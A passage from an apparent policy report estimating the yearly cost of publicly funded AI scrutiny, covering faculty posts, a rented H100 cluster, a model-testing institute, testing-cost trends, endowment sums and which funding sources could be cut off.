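| Total | $399,000 | $1,073,000 |

The research money would be enough to rent two to six chips for a year at October 2026 prices, or to run a modest experiment with human participants. Overhead, which covers buildings, administration and compliance, makes up a third of the high figure, so a funder who wanted to save money would probably start by negotiating the overhead rate.

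### The price of chips

The H100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2022, is a convenient unit for estimating costs because many companies rent it out. Its rental price has risen as it has aged. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the hourly rate on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By mid-October 2026, an index of transactions was at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Nebius, a large rental company, charges $4.50 an hour for chips rented without a long commitment (Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*).

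A cluster of 1,000 chips running nonstop for a year (8,760 hours) uses 8.76 million chip-hours, which cost $21.9 million at $2.50 an hour. The estimate ranges from $20.6 million at the March contract price to $39.4 million at the Nebius price, though a buyer would have struggled to get the March price by the autumn.

Government budgeting could push the cost of a public cluster toward the high figure. Rental companies prefer contracts of at least a year, and some customers now pay a fifth or more of a long contract in advance. A university that does not know its next appropriation may be unable to sign a long contract. Paying Nebius's rate instead of the October transaction price would cost it an extra $15.4 million a year. When chips are scarce, money may not be enough. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis asked providers for as few as 64 chips, and half of them had sold out.

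### Three sizes of programme

| Yearly cost, in millions | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| 100 university posts | $40 | $107 |
| **Posts only** | **$40** | **$107** |
| 1,000 chips | $21 | $39 |
| Cluster engineers (5 at $250,000, or 10 at $400,000) | $1 | $4 |
| **Posts and cluster** | **$62** | **$150** |
| 100 institute staff (at $250,000 or $400,000) | $25 | $40 |
| Testing fees | $4 | $44 |
| Secure facilities | $5 | $20 |
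| **Posts, cluster and institute** | **$96** | **$254** |

The posts alone would support researchers who study models through paid interfaces, run experiments with members of the public or analyse incidents. The cluster would let professors study the internals of open-weight models and retrain them. It would provide ten chips per professor, compared with about four for a typical academic today, and professors could pool their chips for large experiments. Together, the 1,000 chips would have enough memory to hold dozens of copies of a trillion-parameter model.

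The institute would test models before release, which requires the developer's permission or a law. The testing fees are calculated for 20 tests on each of ten models a year, at either $20,000 or $220,000 a test. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports both prices, which are what the research group spent on one model's attempts at unsolved mathematics problems. Many hazard tests would be cheaper because they need only short answers. A developer might also waive the fees, but it could then end the testing by reinstating them.

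The estimate for secure facilities, which covers guarded rooms, isolated computers and background checks, is the least certain in the table because the cost depends on how much protection developers demand for their unreleased models. Still, the institute's share of the total, $34 million to $104 million, seems reasonable compared with Britain's AISI, which has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about $80 million.

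### What a frontier training run would add

None of these estimates includes the cost of training a frontier model. In 2024 Elon Musk's AI company began using a cluster of 100,000 chips. Renting that many H100s for 90 days would take 216 million chip-hours and cost between $508 million and $972 million, about four to five times the yearly cost of everything in the table. This excludes failed runs, data and staff. Newer clusters are larger, and one European proposal calls for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, each of which contains two B200 chips. The B200 rented for $6.75 an hour in September 2026, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). At that price, renting all 400,000 chips for 90 days would cost about $5.8 billion, though a buyer on that scale would get a discount.

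Most scrutiny does not need such a run, because testers work on models that someone else has already trained. The main exception is research on where a dangerous ability comes from. To learn whether a certain kind of training data causes it, a researcher would ideally train the same model twice, with and without that data. She can do this with small models, or by giving an existing open-weight model extra training. In 90 days the 1,000-chip cluster could supply a hundredth of the computing time used in the 100,000-chip run. Experiments on that scale would miss anything that appears only in the largest models, but evaluators inside the companies could look for it during runs the companies are already paying for.

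A public body that trained its own frontier model would also acquire a stake in it, as the Atomic Energy Commission had in nuclear power.

### How testing costs are moving

Testing is getting cheaper and more expensive at the same time. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, worked out what it cost to run three standard tests, or benchmarks, on models available between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the amount of text each model read and wrote by the lowest market price at the time. They then fitted this equation for each benchmark:

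log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit stretches out scores near 0 and 100 percent, where each extra point is harder to gain. The coefficient β₂ gives the change in price over time for models with the same score. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the price of a given score fell about fivefold a year on graduate-level science questions and nearly twelvefold on competition mathematics. The estimate for software repair was also close to fivefold, but it relied on only 13 data points, and its margin of error included the possibility of no fall.

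Meanwhile, the cost of running the best model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The newest models are generally larger and write out much more reasoning before they answer. If both trends continued, repeating a $20,000 test a year later would cost $2,000 to $4,000 on a model of the same ability, but $60,000 to $360,000 on that year's best model. The low estimate's $4 million in testing fees would grow to between $12 million and $72 million. The upward trend is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, which is too few to project more than about a year ahead.

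Hazard testers mostly care about the best models, so they face the rising price. They can cap their spending, as Epoch AI did, but then they learn less. Epoch's benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, contains 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Epoch gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 per attempt. Nearly every attempt used the full amount, so the five runs must have cost about $102,000 in total. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

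Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and it solved three more. By then, spending on that model had passed $220,000. The successful attempts cost only $47 to $1,384 each, so nearly all the money went on failures. Someone looking for a rare dangerous behaviour may also have to pay for many attempts, since a model that behaves well once may behave badly on the fourth try. A tester who can afford only one attempt might wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

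Tests also become less useful over time. By late October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI (2026). Once solutions are published, developers may train later models on them, and a correct answer is then weak evidence of a model's ability. A testing institute would have to keep paying for new tests as well as for running them.

### Comparison with other programmes

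The 1987 aircraft campaign that confirmed what was destroying Antarctic ozone cost $10 million to $15 million, or about $29 million to $44 million today after adjusting for US consumer prices. Those six weeks of flights cost about as much as 100 university posts for a year at the low estimate. The federal grants that F. Sherwood Rowland was managing in 1988 would be worth about $2.2 million today, enough for five posts at the low estimate or two at the high one. The total cost of ozone research would be far higher, since it would include NASA's satellites.

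Congress set up a task force to plan the NAIRR, the government's computing resource for researchers. NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, or $433 million a year. Most of this, $2.25 billion, was for the resources themselves, with $750 million of new investment every two years because the equipment ages quickly. Running the NAIRR would take another $55 million to $65 million a year. The full programme for scrutiny would cost between a fifth and three-fifths as much as the NAIRR, which was meant for every kind of AI research, including training demanding models. Actual funding may fall well short of such estimates, as the NAIRR's operations centre received an award of only $35 million in 2026.

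European proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva, would cost much more. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, asks for €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, mainly for computing power. That is more than 40 times the high yearly estimate for the posts, cluster and institute. According to the International Center for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, the centre would probably need the 200,000 GB200 units mentioned above, on at most five campuses. Science|Business reports that two European research associations have asked for even more, €100 billion over six years.

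These proposals are expensive because they aim to build competitive models. They are meant to strengthen Europe's economy as well as make AI trustworthy. The International Center for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* expects some of the money to come from industry, technology licensing and renting out computing power. A laboratory that depended on licence fees would have a reason to play down the dangers of the technology it licensed.

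Companies spend far more. In one quarter of 2026, Nebius signed four customer contracts averaging more than $1 billion each, according to CNA's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*. One such contract would pay for the full programme for about four years at the high estimate, or ten at the low one. Microsoft was reportedly aiming to have 1.8 million AI chips by the end of 2024, or 1,800 for every chip in the proposed cluster. Public researchers could not match that, but they do not need that many chips for testing.

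### Endowing the posts

A university can free a post from yearly budgets by investing a sum of money and spending only part of its value each year:

Capital = yearly cost ÷ payout rate

At a payout of 4.5 percent, a post that costs $400,000 a year needs about $8.9 million.

| What the endowment pays for | Yearly cost per post | Capital per post | Capital for 100 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary, benefits and payroll tax, low | $169,000 | $3.8 million | $376 million |
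| Salary, benefits and payroll tax, high | $317,000 | $7.0 million | $704 million |
| Whole post, low | $400,000 | $8.9 million | $889 million |
| Whole post, high | $1,073,000 | $23.8 million | $2.4 billion |

The payout rate is slightly cautious by current standards. NACUBO and Commonfund's *2025 NACUBO-Commonfund Study of Endowments*, a survey of 657 institutions, reports that they withdrew an average of 4.9 percent in the 2025 fiscal year. But it also reports an average return of 6.6 percent a year over 25 years, and inflation offset about 2.5 points of that, so an endowment that paid out more than about 4 percent would have slowly lost purchasing power. At 4 percent, the $400,000 post needs a $10 million endowment.

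These sums are large but not unusual for universities. The institutions surveyed received nearly $14 billion in new endowment gifts that year, and fully endowing 100 posts at the low price would take about 6 percent of that. They already spend roughly $3 billion a year from their endowments on faculty posts.

Endowing only the salaries would cost less than half as much as endowing the whole posts at the low price. It would protect the researcher's income, but she would still have to apply for grants to pay for postdocs and chips, much like a tenured professor whose university guarantees her full salary. Adding $50,000 a year of research money would take another $1.1 million of endowment per post. The extra money could keep a small project going after a grant was cancelled, but it wouldn't be enough to run a laboratory.

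An endowment that pays for scrutiny of AI may hold shares in AI companies, which gives the university a small stake in their success. NACUBO and Commonfund attribute part of the 2025 endowment returns to investors' enthusiasm for AI. A finding that caused AI shares to fall could shrink the fund that paid for the research. The university could avoid this by excluding AI companies from the fund, though it might earn less.

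### Who could stop the money

| Source of money | Who could stop it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | Congress, by not renewing it; the White House, by withholding it; the agency, by ending grants | Within a year, and sometimes within weeks |
| Levy on AI developers | Congress, by repealing it; the agency that collects it, by holding back payments; developers, by winning a lawsuit | Repeal takes a new law, but an agency could delay payments at once |
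| Endowment | The university's trustees, if they break or reinterpret the gift's terms; bad investments | Usually over years |

An annual appropriation needs the least money at the start, and voters can hold someone responsible for how it is spent. But critics can try to end it every year, and the grant cancellations of 2025 showed that an administration may cut off funding before the next annual decision.

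A levy would make the companies that create the risk pay for studying it. The rate could be low. SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's annualised revenue at over $25 billion in spring 2026, and 1 percent of that would almost cover the high estimate for the full programme. If every large developer paid, the rate would be lower still. Unlike the carmakers that fund the Health Effects Institute, developers could not withdraw their funding if they disliked a result.

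If money from a levy goes into the general budget, Congress must still appropriate it each year, so little changes. Sending it straight to an independent board would give officials fewer ways to interfere. A levy based on revenue would also tie research funding to the industry's growth, so a finding that reduced sales would reduce the funding. A fixed charge on each large developer would largely avoid this, but it would be a bigger burden for the smaller ones.

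An endowment is the hardest kind of funding to stop once the money has arrived. Even an endowment from an AI company could be fairly independent, because a donor who has already given all the money cannot threaten to withhold the next payment. The university would need to keep the donor out of appointments and refuse any condition on what the professor studies. Congress could still tax the income, as it already does for the richest private universities, and an endowment cannot easily grow when testing becomes more expensive.

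The three sources therefore suit different costs. Salaries are the best use of endowment money because they are predictable and an interruption in funding would harm them most. A levy suits testing fees, which rise as developers release more powerful models. Appropriations could pay for the cluster, preferably several years at a time so that its managers could sign long contracts.

### Access and pay

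Some critics would argue that researchers lack access to models more than they lack money, which is largely true of the testing institute. Without permission to examine unreleased models, its staff could do little more than university researchers with a paid account, and a legal right of access would help them more than a doubled budget would. A government that grants this right should still fund enough testers to use it, since a few dozen cannot examine every new model properly.

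But most of the proposed spending does not depend on developers' permission to see unreleased models. The posts and the cluster, which account for about 60 to 65 percent of the full programme, would support research on open-weight models, released products and the effects of AI on people, as in the persuasion experiments that AISI funded. Developers could still obstruct some of this research by closing accounts. It would be sensible to fund the posts first, then the cluster, and to build the institute at full size only once it has secure access.

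The objection about pay is harder to answer. AAUP reports that average faculty salaries, after inflation, are about 9.5 percent lower than in 2019, while pay for the most sought-after AI researchers in industry has risen to about $1.94 million a year. Paying all 100 institute staff that much would cost $194 million and raise the high estimate for the full programme from $254 million to $408 million. The new total is still less than the NAIRR task force wanted to spend each year, but few governments would accept salaries so far above those of their other scientists.

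Public institutes probably would not have to match AI company salaries. AISI has hired from leading AI companies on a budget that could not support such salaries, and some researchers will accept lower pay for a permanent post and the freedom to publish. Pay is a bigger obstacle to hiring the few people who know how to train a frontier model. A public institute might have to borrow them from companies for a year or two, with rules about what they may work on when they go back.

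A shortage of trained people could also slow hiring, whatever the salary. The American departments in CRA's survey hired 259 assistant professors across all of computing in 2025. Filling 100 posts in one year would take nearly two-fifths as many people, and most of the 259 study something else. Hiring 20 a year for five years would be more realistic and would give the first postdocs time to become candidates for the later posts.
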